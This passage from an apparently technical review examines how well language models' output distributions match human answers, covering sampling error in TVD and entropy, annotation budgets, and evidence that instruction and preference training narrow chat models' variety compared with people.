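An ECE of 0.02 doesn't show that GPT-2's probabilities match the writers' distribution in each context, since even the constant forecast has an ECE of 0. Ilia and Aziz trained GPT-2 further on some of the Provo passages to check whether unfamiliar kinds of text explained the mismatch. On the remaining passages, the distance between its probabilities and people's guesses was 0.66, no better than before. This makes unfamiliar text an unlikely explanation, but it can't rule out a difference between writing and guessing, because the extra training again used the writers' words.

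Models can also be better than people at predicting text. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess the next token of web pages. They were right 29 per cent of the time and GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time. Even a model with 125 million parameters did better than every participant. The gap was considerably smaller for tokens that are whole words. Pooling people's guesses may not remove the gap, since Shlegeris and colleagues cite a study of a podcast transcript in which 50 people's combined guesses were right 28 per cent of the time and GPT-2's were right 36 per cent of the time.

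By contrast, Eisape and colleagues found that on Provo, the share of people who guessed each word gave the author's word a higher average log probability than any of the five models they tested did. But they estimated the human shares in a way that avoided zero probabilities, which limits the penalty when nobody guessed the author's word. A model has to divide its probability among tens of thousands of possible words and can receive a much larger penalty, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

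### Does better prediction of text bring models closer to guesses?

Still, the words people write and the words they guess have a lot in common, and up to a point a model that learns to predict one also gets better at predicting the other. Eisape and colleagues ranked their five models by how well they predicted the writers' words and by how closely they matched the students' guesses. The two rankings were identical, with the large version of GPT-2 first and a simple model that counts five-word sequences last.

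They also trained an older type of neural network on a mixture of the two targets:

loss = α × D + (1 − α) × S,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the human shares, and S is the negative log probability of the author's word. With α at 0, the model learns only from authors, and with α at 1 only from guesses. On passages it had not trained on, D fell from 3.8 at α = 0 to 3.6 at α = 0.65, its lowest value. The improvement was small, but a mixture did better than guesses alone, which suggests that the authors' words contain useful information about what people will guess.

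*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) found a similar trend across seven sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text. The study used the 3,085 unfinished sentences with at least 100 answers each. Larger models generally ranked the answers more like people did, while longer training brought diminishing gains. The best model, with 2.8 billion parameters, gave probabilities that had a correlation of 0.49 with the share of people who gave each answer. Words that three quarters of people gave received a probability of only about 0.25.

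Part of the apparent severe lack of confidence in that last figure comes from how the comparison selects words. If two sets of probabilities agree only moderately, the words that score highest in one will usually score lower in the other. "Role" shows the same effect in reverse, since writers use it 94 per cent of the time after "He played a key" but only 42 per cent of students gave it. A test of whether Pythia spreads its probability too widely would also have to start from the words the model rates most probable and check how many people gave them.

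The tasks also differed, as Jacobs and colleagues say the participants provided the final word of each sentence, while the models could continue with any word. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people's top answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". GPT-2's top five included "black" and "bad", which are reasonable next words but can't end the sentence. Smith and Levy's examples show a similar pattern, even though their students could write more than one word. No student continued with "early" or "hot", although writers do. People seem to guess the noun and leave out any adjective before it, while a model that has learned from writing will put some of its probability on the adjective.

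These results mostly concern small or old models. *Can LLMs capture stable human-generated sentence entropy measures?* (Pivel-Villanueva, Sterner and Knolle, 2026) extends the comparison to GPT-4o, with sentences in German and English. It compares entropy, which can match even when a model's most probable words differ from the ones people guess, so it is a narrower test than the TVD.

### Guesses and readers' expectations

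Guesses might still be the better standard if they reveal what people expect as they read. People read expected words faster, so Smith and Levy compared how well guesses and corpus counts predicted the reading times of 38 other students. The guesses predicted reading times even after the researchers accounted for the corpus counts, but adding the counts to the guesses didn't improve the predictions. Some of the difference between the words people guess and the words they write therefore seems to reflect readers' expectations, not just the guessing task.

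Later studies found that language models predict reading times better than human guesses do, which seems to favour the models as a measure of expectations. Nair and Oh confirmed this for GPT-2 on four of six sets of reading times. But when they estimated GPT-2's probabilities by sampling as many words for each context as there were human guesses, GPT-2 was no longer the better predictor. Its advantage came at least partly from its precise probabilities for rare words, which 40 to 90 guesses can't provide.

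Nair and Oh also point out that guessers have unlimited time and give one answer each, whereas readers form expectations quickly and may have several at once. There are therefore three human distributions: what people write, what they guess, and what they expect while reading. The TVD of 0.64 measures GPT-2's distance from what people guess. It combines GPT-2's errors about writing with the difference between writing and guessing, and the Provo Corpus can't separate the two because each passage has only one author. Smith and Levy's openings could separate them, because thousands of writers have already continued many of those openings. Researchers could sample a model's continuations of "In the winter and" and check whether the share that begin with "spring" is closer to the writers' 66 per cent or the students' 40 per cent.

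## How much can five, ten or forty references tell?

References are a sample of what people would produce, and a small sample rarely has the same proportions as the population. A model could therefore match the human distribution exactly and still appear to differ from it. The size of this error depends on the number of references and on the measure. Adding more inputs reduces some kinds of error but not others.

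### What a perfect model scores

Suppose people answer a question "yes" or "no" equally often, and a model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Five references can't divide evenly. Of the 32 equally likely sequences of five answers, 20 divide three to two, which gives a total variation distance (TVD) of 0.1. Another 10 divide four to one, for a TVD of 0.3, and in the last 2 everyone agrees, for a TVD of 0.5. The average is

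(20 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.5) / 32 = 0.1875,

or about 0.19, although the true distance is 0. The table gives the same average for other numbers of references, along with two related cases.

| References | Exact model, even yes-or-no split | Two groups of people, even split | Exact model, 20 equally likely answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
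| 40 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.26 |

For an even split, the exact model's average error is roughly 0.4/√n with n references, so halving the error takes four times as many references. Two groups of people score worse than the exact model because both groups have sampling error. The last column shows that the error is much larger when people could give many different answers.

Sampling error can lower the TVD on a particular input, but on average it never makes the TVD smaller than the true distance. Using more inputs doesn't remove this upward bias. With five references per question, a perfect model's average TVD over a million evenly split questions would still be 0.19.

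A score of 0.19 therefore means little without a human control, and the control has to use groups of the right size. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on the evenly split question. Its TVD from five references averages 0.25, the same as the average between two groups of five people. The model appears to match people as well as other people do, but only because it reports exact probabilities while the second group has only five answers. If we instead draw five samples from the model and use their shares, its average TVD rises to 0.29, above the 0.25 between groups of people.

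A fair control splits the references into two equal groups and uses one as the target. It then compares both the other group and an equally large set of model samples with that target. If the model's distribution matches the human one, the two comparisons give the same result on average. This leaves only half of the references for the target. Repeating the split and averaging the results reduces the effect of any one split, but the results still depend on the same people.

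### When a wrong model scores better

Now suppose that 70 per cent of people say "yes", and compare three models by their average TVD:

| Model's probability of "yes" | Against 1 reference | Against 5 references | Against the true distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.173 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.3 |

With one reference, the model that is certain of "yes" scores best. With five, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 80 per cent narrowly beats one that gives it the correct 70 per cent. This happens because the average absolute difference from a varying number is smallest at its median, not its mean. The median number of "yes" answers among five people is four, or 80 per cent. With ten or forty references, the median is exactly 70 per cent, and the correct model scores best.

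Rare answers require more references than this. On a yes-or-no question with five references, the best report gives no probability to an answer that fewer than 13 per cent of people would choose, because most samples of five don't contain it. With forty references, the threshold falls to 1.7 per cent. Researchers who choose a model by its TVD from five references could therefore pick one that leaves out minority answers.

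Baan and colleagues (2022) call their TVD measure a proper scoring rule, unlike the expected calibration error, and cite Gneiting and Raftery (2007). This is true of the distance to the true human distribution, which is 0 only when the model's distribution is the same, but not of the distance to a few observed answers, as the table shows. The difference hardly matters for ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes per item. If people split 75–20–5 on an item, a model with those exact probabilities would score about 0.04 against 100 votes, far below RoBERTa's 0.26.

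Equal group sizes don't solve this problem. With one answer in each group, two people disagree 42 per cent of the time, but a model that always outputs "yes" disagrees with a person only 30 per cent of the time. The model would score better than the human control even though its answers never vary.

Squaring the differences does solve it. If p̂ is the share of n references that gave each answer, p the true human probability and q the model's, then on average

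Σ(q − p̂)² = Σ(q − p)² + (1 − Σp²)/n.

The last term is the effect of sampling. It depends on people and on n but not on the model, so it adds the same amount to every model's score, and the truthful model has the best average score with any number of references. With five references, the model that reports 0.7 averages 0.084 and the one that reports 0.8 averages 0.104.

### Answers that nobody happened to give

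An answer can be common and still be missing from a small sample. If 45 per cent of people would give an answer, there is a 5 per cent chance that none of five references contains it (0.55⁵). If about 7 per cent would give it, there is the same chance that none of forty references contains it. The absence of a model's answer from five references is therefore weak evidence that people wouldn't give it.

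The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the answers that occur once to estimate how much a sample has missed:

share of future answers that will be new ≈ (answers seen exactly once) / n.

If forty students guess a word and nine of their words occur only once, the estimate is 9/40, so about 22 per cent of further guesses would be words that none of the forty gave. The note in the European Parliament's records appears 798 times with 36 distinct translations, so its estimate can't exceed 36/798, or 4.5 per cent, which means that sample is nearly complete.

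The five replies about the parcel are at the other extreme. All five differ, so the estimated chance that the next reply would be new is 100 per cent. Counting by meaning groups "To whom?" with the request for the address, since both ask about the destination. Three kinds of reply then occur only once, and the estimate falls to 60 per cent. Even this is unreliable, because some of the replies come from the same annotator.

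The unseen share also sets a minimum for a perfect model's TVD. The model gives the unseen answers their true probability, while the sample gives them none, so the TVD is at least that probability. If the unseen answers have a total probability of 0.2, even a perfect model scores 0.2 or more. For a dataset of next-word guesses, the Good–Turing estimate is a quick way to check how low a score could reasonably be.

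Missing answers affect entropy even more. The entropy estimated from n references is at most log₂ n bits, which occurs when all the references are different. This limit is 2.32 bits for five references, 3.32 for ten and 5.32 for forty. With 20 equally likely answers, the true entropy is 4.32 bits, but estimates from five references average about 2.1. Even with two equally likely answers, the true entropy is 1 bit and estimates from five references average 0.83.

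A model's entropy, calculated from its exact probabilities or from thousands of samples, doesn't have this error, so a perfect model will look too uncertain when compared with an entropy estimated from five people. A standard correction adds (m − 1)/(2n) to the estimate, where m is the number of possible answers and the entropy uses natural logarithms. For ChaosNLI, with three labels and 100 votes, the correction is only 0.01, so sampling can't explain RoBERTa's average entropy errors of −0.26 before temperature scaling and 0.12 after it. For open-ended text, nobody knows m, and a correction meant for large samples is of little use with five references.

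### What one reference can show

Averaged over people's answers, the log score has two parts:

average log score = human entropy + divergence,

where the divergence (the Kullback–Leibler divergence from people to the model) is 0 only if the model has the human distribution. Human entropy is the same for every model. The difference between two models' log scores is therefore an unbiased estimate of the difference between their divergences, even with one reference per input. In the example where 70 per cent of people say "yes", a model that reports 0.7 averages 0.611 and one that reports 0.8 averages 0.639, so the truthful model wins.

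The log score alone doesn't show how far the better model is from people. The slightly wrong model could average 0.639 on this question, but so could a perfect model on a question where people are more divided. To tell these cases apart, we would have to subtract human entropy, and estimating it from a few references brings back the error described above. With five references, the estimate averages 0.49 instead of 0.611, so a perfect model would appear to have a divergence of 0.12.

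Like the energy score, the log score can therefore rank models with one reference per input, but it can't show whether the best model matches the human distribution.

### What a second reference adds

Measuring directly how much people differ takes at least two references. The distance between two people's texts is an unbiased estimate of the average distance between people for that input. More references make the estimate more precise without changing its expected value. The same holds for distances between a model's samples, and for distances between samples and references. The difference of averages and the energy distance are both sums of such terms, so they are unbiased too, as long as the calculation never compares a text with itself.

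Suppose again that 70 per cent of people say "yes", while a model says it with probability 0.9. With the same-or-different distance, the true energy distance is 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. The estimate from two references, using the model's exact probabilities, depends on which two people happened to answer:

| Two references | Chance | Estimated energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| both "yes" | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| one of each | 0.42 | −0.18 |
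| both "no" | 0.09 | 1.62 |

No single estimate is close to 0.08, and the middle one is negative, which a true energy distance can't be. But the average, weighted by probability, is exactly 0.08. Over 1,000 such questions, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) would be about 0.016. That is small enough to show that the model differs from people, but we would still know almost nothing about any particular question.

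These measures average 0 for a model with the human distribution, however few references there are, so they don't need a human control to show what a perfect model would score. A control can still help show how much they vary by chance.

The Wasserstein distance between two lists of text distances also has a target of 0, but a sampled estimate is usually higher because the distance can't be negative, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. For the evenly split question with the same-or-different distance, the Wasserstein distance between the lists of two groups from the same population averages 0.07 for groups of ten people, 0.14 for groups of five, and 0.5 when one group has two people and the other has three.

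Small samples therefore distort the Wasserstein distance but not the difference of averages. Giulianelli and colleagues report both, which is reasonable as long as the control for the Wasserstein distance uses groups of the right size.

### Checking the published controls

The figure of 0.5 supports Giulianelli and colleagues' decision not to make a human control for dialogue. Splitting five replies into two groups leaves one distance between replies in the smaller group and three in the larger. The researchers' finding that DialoGPT's replies vary too much doesn't depend on a control, because it is based on the difference between averages over 1,028 conversations.

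For the other tasks, they compared ten samples from the model with up to ten references. The control split those references into two equal groups of at most five texts each. Five texts give only 10 pairwise distances, while ten give 45, so the control had more upward bias than the model's scores, which favours the model. For words in stories, the cross-variability score was 0.053 and the control was 0.026, and a control with larger groups would probably have been lower. The conclusion that most generators are in the same range as people is therefore weaker than it looks, while the finding that OpusMT's translations vary too little is stronger.

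The controls for ChaosNLI have the opposite problem, because the 20 votes in each are also among the 100 that Baan and colleagues scored them against. If the 100 votes had come from people other than those 20, the squared sampling error would be proportional to 1/20 + 1/100 = 0.06. With the overlap, it is proportional to 1/20 − 1/100 = 0.04. Distance scales with the square root of this error, so the overlap shrinks typical distances by about 18 per cent. Scoring each group of 20 against the other 80 votes would have avoided this with almost no extra work.

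Even after the correction, RoBERTa does worse than a sample of 20 votes. Sampling error is greatest on an item that people divide evenly among the three labels. On such an item, 20 votes would be about 0.11 from the 100 votes that include them and 0.14 from 100 new ones. RoBERTa's average distance over all items was 0.26.

For the human control on the Provo Corpus, Ilia and Aziz split the roughly 40 guesses for each context into two groups of about 20. They repeated the split 20 times and averaged the results. They estimated GPT-2's probabilities from 1,000 samples and those of BLOOM and ChatGPT from 40. They don't make clear whether they compared the models with one group or with all of the guesses. In either case, the models had less sampling error than the control, so the comparison somewhat favored them.

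The researchers did check some of these choices. They took samples of 10, 20, 40 and 100 from GPT-2's 1,000 to see how much the distances changed, and settled on 40 as a compromise between reducing error and keeping the sample small. They also repeated the experiment that replaces some of GPT-2's distributions with human ones, using groups of 10 and 20 people, and got similar results.

The published figures put limits on the true distance between GPT-2 and the students' distribution. Sampling error raises the average TVD, so the true distance is at most the measured 0.64. The error added at most 0.42, the control's average TVD, because a sample is on average no farther from its population than from another sample of the same size. The true distance is therefore at least 0.64 − 0.42 = 0.22, and GPT-2's overlap with people is between 36 per cent, the measured value, and 78 per cent. The gap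 of 0.22 between GPT-2 and the control is a lower bound on the true distance, not an estimate of it.

### More references or more inputs?

With a fixed budget, collecting more references per input means covering fewer inputs. Baan and colleagues (2024) list as an open problem how many annotations are needed to estimate the human distribution reliably. The number depends on what researchers want to estimate.

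Consider the difference between a model's self-variability and people's, averaged over N inputs. Chance affects this average in two ways. The references for an input may not be typical of people, and the inputs may not be typical of the task. If people split evenly on every question and we know the model's probabilities exactly, the standard error with n references per input is

√[(s² + 0.25 / pairs) / N], where pairs = n(n − 1)/2

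and s is the standard deviation of the true difference from one input to another. With 1,000 references to spend, the results are:

| Inputs | References per input | Standard error if s = 0.1 | Standard error if s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.015 | 0.029 |
| 25 | 40 | 0.020 | 0.040 |

Going from two references per input to five helps a great deal, because five references make ten pairs instead of one. Beyond five, the gain soon disappears, and having fewer inputs starts to matter more. If the model's error differs a lot between inputs, it is better to use more inputs with fewer references each. In this example, datasets with five to ten references per input are well designed for measuring an average difference, though they provide little information about any one input.

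The TVD needs more references per input because extra inputs don't remove its bias. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studied the trade-off between inputs and references per input, using simulations based on real sets of human labels. One artificial model had the human distribution, and another took 30 per cent of its probability from a random distribution. The paper looked for the smallest total number of human responses needed to tell the two models apart reliably. The table shows the results for three datasets, with the approximate number of inputs calculated from the other figures.

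| Labels | Measure | Total responses | Responses per input | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | accuracy | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 |
| | TVD | 1,000 | 120 | 8 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | accuracy | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| | TVD | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| Offensive texts | accuracy | 2,500 | 2 | 1,250 |
| | TVD | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |

Accuracy against the most common answer worked best with one or two responses per input. The TVD required half as many responses in total as accuracy on one dataset and less than half as many on the other two, but they had to be concentrated on a few inputs. The lower total makes sense, since the TVD uses the whole distribution of responses while accuracy uses only the most common answer.

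This result doesn't justify building a test set of only seven inputs. In the simulation, the worse model is damaged by the same proportion on every input, so a few inputs are enough to show that it is worse. A real model may do well on most inputs and badly on a particular kind, which seven inputs could easily miss. The simulation also gives each artificial model as many responses per input as there are people. Part of the benefit of more responses therefore comes from sampling the models more, which costs far less than paying more people. Even within the study, the best design depends on the statistic. Pandita and colleagues found that the most precise estimates of the average TVD on these three datasets came with only 5 to 7 responses per input.

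*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same group, used numerical ratings and found that 5 to 10 responses per item were too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, comparing models by their average error took at least 25 raters per item. More raters also helped when the measure was a Wasserstein distance between ratings. But when the researchers only counted the items on which one model beat the other, adding items helped more than adding raters. If one model has an error of 0.10 and another 0.12, a small change in either usually leaves the winner the same, so measuring each error more exactly adds little.

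That explains why studies of rankings reach a different conclusion. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared one rating for each of n documents with two ratings for half as many. The single ratings gave consistently more stable rankings of systems, so the study recommends spending the budget on more items. It compared only one rating with two, and people rated the systems' outputs rather than writing references. The result is consistent with how the log score works, since that score can rank models with one reference per input, but it has no bearing on whether a model's spread matches people's.

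Decisions between two outcomes also need less data than exact measurements. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether a language model can stand in for human annotators, uses three annotations per item. Models that passed with 300 items had usually passed with about 100. The underlying statistic needed more items to stabilize, especially on datasets where people often disagreed.

Describing people's disagreement itself takes many more labels per input. In *More Labels or Cases?*, Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues (2024) fitted ChaosNLI votes with a statistical model that assumes each item has one true label, which people sometimes miss. They then refitted the model to random subsets of the data to see how much its boundaries between labels moved. With 1,000 items, the boundaries were unstable at 5 votes per item and fairly stable at 25, and they improved little beyond 50. With 5,000 votes in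 total, 50 items with 100 votes each gave boundaries that varied but were about right on average, while 1,000 items with 5 votes each gave unreliable ones. The model estimates these boundaries from all the items together, so 25 votes may still be too few to describe a single item.

An older result seems more encouraging. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017) collected 1,000 labels per example and compared samples of workers with the full crowd. The average divergence was very low with only 15 or 20 labels. As in the ChaosNLI control, the samples came from the crowd they were compared with, but 20 labels out of 1,000 overlap too little to matter. A more important limitation is that the average divergence can be low even if the errors on some examples are large. When half of all people choose a label, its share in a sample has a standard error of 22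 percentage points with five people, 11 with 20, 8 with 40 and still 5 with 100.

All of these calculations treat the answers as independent, but in most datasets the same people answer for many inputs. Homan and colleagues acknowledge ignoring this dependence. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) follows annotators across the items they rate, and recommends that dataset builders seriously consider using more annotators per item. The Provo Corpus is an extreme case, because its 2,687 contexts come from just 55 passages, each with its own group of students. Treating each context as a separate experiment would make the results look more certain than they are, so standard errors should come from resampling whole passages and the students who read them.

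## Do chat models vary less than people?

Chat models vary less than people in most tests that include human answers. Companies first train a *base model* to predict text, then use *instruction tuning* to train it on examples of requests and suitable responses. *Preference training* makes the model more likely to produce responses that people rate highly. Some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics. Most of the models in the earlier comparisons, including GPT-2 and DialoGPT, had no preference training.

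### How much of the human range models reach

In the study that used thousands of uses for a rope, Yang and colleagues measured how many human answers have a similar answer among a model's outputs. They turned every text into an embedding and set a radius ε, the median distance from a human answer to its 15th nearest human neighbour. They then calculated two shares:

- *coverage*, the share of human answers that have at least one model output within ε
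- *in-boundary rate*, the share of model outputs that have at least one human answer within ε

In their example, four people suggest "Lasso cattle", "Lasso cows and steer", "Create a swing" and "Wear it as a belt". A model generates "Lasso cattle", "Create a swing" and "Use it as a lash". The model's first answer is close to both lasso answers and its second matches "Create a swing", so coverage is 3/4. No human answer is close to "Use it as a lash", so the in-boundary rate is 2/3.

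The experiment used five open chat models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were to list uses for a rope, list ten unrelated words, and write Harry Potter fan fiction. The human control replaced the model's answers with a second group of human answers, equal in number.

| | Models, temperature 0.3 | Models, temperature 1 | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, rope uses | 20.8% | 49.5% | 88.9% |
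| Coverage, unrelated words | 22.0% | 55.2% | 89.4% |
| Coverage, fan fiction | 39.9% | 53.4% | 88.5% |
| In-boundary rate, rope uses | 97.1% | 91.7% | 90.0% |
| In-boundary rate, unrelated words | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.0% |
| In-boundary rate, fan fiction | 97.3% | 95.9% | 89.9% |

The models' answers fell within the human range slightly more often than people's did, but covered much less of it. For rope uses, this was despite an instruction to give distinct answers and avoid repeats.

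Models missed unusual answers most. Yang and colleagues ranked the human answers from central to peripheral. With the best model setting for each task, coverage was 62 to 75 per cent of the human control's overall, but only 24 to 41 per cent of the control's among the most peripheral 30 per cent of answers. In fan fiction, 19 per cent of the excerpts that one model missed included characters from outside the Harry Potter books, compared with 10 per cent of those it covered.

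Average coverage stayed below the human control's at every radius tested, though a much larger radius raised it to between 76 and 82 per cent of the control's. Two people and two language models also judged whether paired texts were clearly similar. For rope uses, they said yes for 77 per cent of covered answers and 23 per cent of uncovered ones, so the measure works fairly well for that task. It is weaker for stories, where only 32 per cent of covered excerpts clearly shared events with the nearest model text.

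Coverage also doesn't account for frequency, since one similar output counts as much as a thousand. When the researchers pooled all five models at both temperatures, they had ten times as many outputs, and coverage reached 78 to 89 per cent of the human control's. Many of the missing answers are therefore possible for a single model but improbable.

### A hundred answers to the same word

Word associations can be used to compare how often people and models give each answer, as well as how many different answers they give. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, took 490 cue words from a dataset in which about 100 people had responded to each cue with the first words that came to mind. They gave each cue to three chat models 100 times and compared the first answers. For "beach", people gave 30 different answers, and 47 per cent said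 "sand". Qwen said "sand" every time. Mistral said it about as often as people did (49 per cent), but gave only 17 different answers.

The researchers also measured how typical the answers were. For each answer, they took the share of people who gave it, subtracted the average share for the different human answers to that cue, and divided by the standard deviation. The table shows the average number of different answers per cue, with average typicality in brackets.

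| Temperature | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.9 (1.62) | 1.5 (2.07) | 1.1 (2.60) |
| 1 | 14.5 (1.50) | 6.8 (1.81) | 1.4 (2.56) |
| 1.5 | 24.6 (0.97) | 16.5 (1.41) | 1.8 (2.52) |
| 2 | 33.8 (0.63) | 27.5 (1.00) | 2.6 (2.47) |

People gave 38.4 different answers with a typicality of 1.67, so a model that matches them should have about the same two numbers. Qwen's typicality is higher because it repeats popular answers, like the model in the earlier example that always says "yes", so the higher number is not an advantage. At a temperature of 2, Mistral would look like the best match in the table if we only counted different answers, because it gave almost as many as people did, but many of them were words that people rarely or never gave.

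Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that larger models behave more like one typical person. But the three models come from different developers and were trained differently, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

### Recommendations, opinions and purchases

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) compared three chat models with eight people on 100 prompts. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, the people named eight different cars, while all five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. The eight people were the paper's authors. They expected to be less diverse than the public because they all worked or studied at one university, but knowing the benchmark's purpose could have made their answers more varied.

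Chat models' answers to opinion surveys show a similar lack of variation. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had GPT-4o answer questions from American surveys as people with given characteristics, such as age, race and education. When they asked the same question 50 times with the same description, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time in 57 per cent of cases. The many real people who fit each description would presumably disagree with one another, though any one of them might also repeat the same answer. Even when combined across 100 descriptions, GPT-4o's answers had a total variation distance (TVD) of 0.46 from the real survey results.

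Results for newer models are more mixed. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeated an unpublished 2010 experiment on instant noodles with ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw 12 promotions and said whether they would buy noodles, which brand and how many packs. The baseline predicted the same pooled human distribution for every promotion. On quantity, its Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.64, while the best model's was 1.47. The baseline has the advantage of using the human answers themselves, so a narrow loss to it would mean little, but this gap is large. Four models bought noodles under every promotion. On brand choice, several models beat the baseline, though GPT-5.2 only equalled it. Prompting the models to reason before answering made them match people less well.

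Models may match the broad topics of human answers more easily than their proportions. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (France and Albinsson, 2026) compared the associations that 173 students and models including ChatGPT 5.1 gave for five American cities. The topics overlapped substantially, but the answers differed in style and in how their diversity arose.

### Studies that only count variety

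Many reports of narrow output include no human answers, so they can't show how much people would have varied. The main *NoveltyBench* ranking, for example, counts how many meaningfully different responses a model gives in ten attempts at each of 1,100 prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76, GPT-4o 2.88 and the smallest Llama model 6.74. But the smallest Llama scored below GPT-4o on a combined measure of variety and quality, which suggests that many of its extra answers were poor.

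Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim of this kind in *Artificial Hivemind*, which introduced the Infinity-Chat prompts. They asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor about time and reported two main clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that 80.5 per cent of answers used a river and 13.6 per cent a weaver, while the rest were spread across many rarer comparisons. The answers were still highly concentrated, but time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

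Their more important objection is to the standard of comparison. Jiang and colleagues treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format, so they will be more similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 per cent of same-prompt pairs with different ideas exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but without human answers we can't tell whether people would converge as much.

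### The same model before and after training

Comparing a base model with its chat version shows what the later training changes. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four versions that had been given different forms of this training. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base model came fairly close to choosing each number equally often, while all four trained versions favoured 7. The trained versions also did worse at rock paper scissors against a program that had access to their move probabilities, because their moves were more predictable.

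*The Alignment Tax* (2026) took ten answers to each of 200 questions from the base and chat versions of Qwen3-14B and grouped them by shared word pairs. The base model averaged 9.26 groups per question and the chat version 3.58. The base model's near-maximum score could include mistakes and rewordings, so it doesn't show that the base model is more like people.

Jang and colleagues avoided that problem by telling models exactly which probabilities to follow, such as 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B. They measured the distance from five such targets after each stage of training for OLMo 2, a model whose developers released every stage:

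| Stage | Average TVD from the target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.321 |
| After preference training | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.442 |

Not all additional training has this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 with further text-prediction training on code was slightly closer to the targets than its base model (0.168 against 0.203), while the instruction-trained version was much farther away, at 0.540.

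Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, attribute more of the similarity to the base model. On 100 of the Infinity-Chat prompts, answers were already very similar after instruction tuning, and later stages made them only slightly more so. They also found that a prompt could make base models converge. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before an unfinished metaphor about time, Llama's base model completed it with a river in 87 per cent of cases, and OLMo 3's with a thief in 85 per cent. Without the opening, Llama's metaphors varied widely.

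In another test, they trained Llama's base model on about 1,000 examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. The model still usually compared time to a river, and learned the sandwich metaphor only when the training data included five to seven copies of that example. This suggests that instruction tuning often strengthens tendencies already present in the base model. But the main metaphor tests cover only five topics and fairly small models, and they include no human metaphors to establish how common rivers should be.

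In both studies, narrowing begins before preference training. Their results differ on how much the later stages add to it, perhaps because following stated probabilities and answering open questions are different tasks.

### Why the 2023 models varied too much

Giulianelli and colleagues found too much variation in dialogue and, less clearly, in stories, partly because they tested DialoGPT and GPT-2, which had no instruction or preference training. Some of DialoGPT's variety came from replies that nobody would give. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) found the same trade-off between variety and quality in Llama 3, whose base version gave more varied but worse answers than its chat version. Later training seems to remove many bad answers along with many good but unusual ones, so a model that varied too much can end up varying too little.

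Flan-T5 had already been instruction-tuned, but after further training on human-written simplifications it varied almost as much as people. A model's final training, and the task it was for, may matter more than whether it was ever instruction-tuned.

This account combines studies with different tasks and measures. A direct test would give the WritingPrompts premises to the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model and compare their stories with the human ones. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compares both kinds of model with people, but it measures how often a reply reuses grammatical structures from the previous turn. Base models reused them about as often as people did, and instruction-tuned models did so more often, largely because their replies contained more structure that could match.

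### Why preference training narrows the distribution

A common form of preference training gives each answer a reward r and maximises the average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

p_start(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

When β is small, training turns small differences in reward into large differences in how often the model gives each answer. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A and 40 per cent prefer B. The usual way of turning such comparisons into rewards makes A's reward higher than B's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58. A model that began by giving each answer half the time would end up giving A about 98 per cent of the time.

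Raters may also favour familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias, report finding it in preference data and consider it a central cause of narrowing. Suppose several answers are equally good, but raters' preference for the familiar adds α log p_start(y | x) to each reward. The solution is then proportional to

p_start(y | x)^(1 + α/β).

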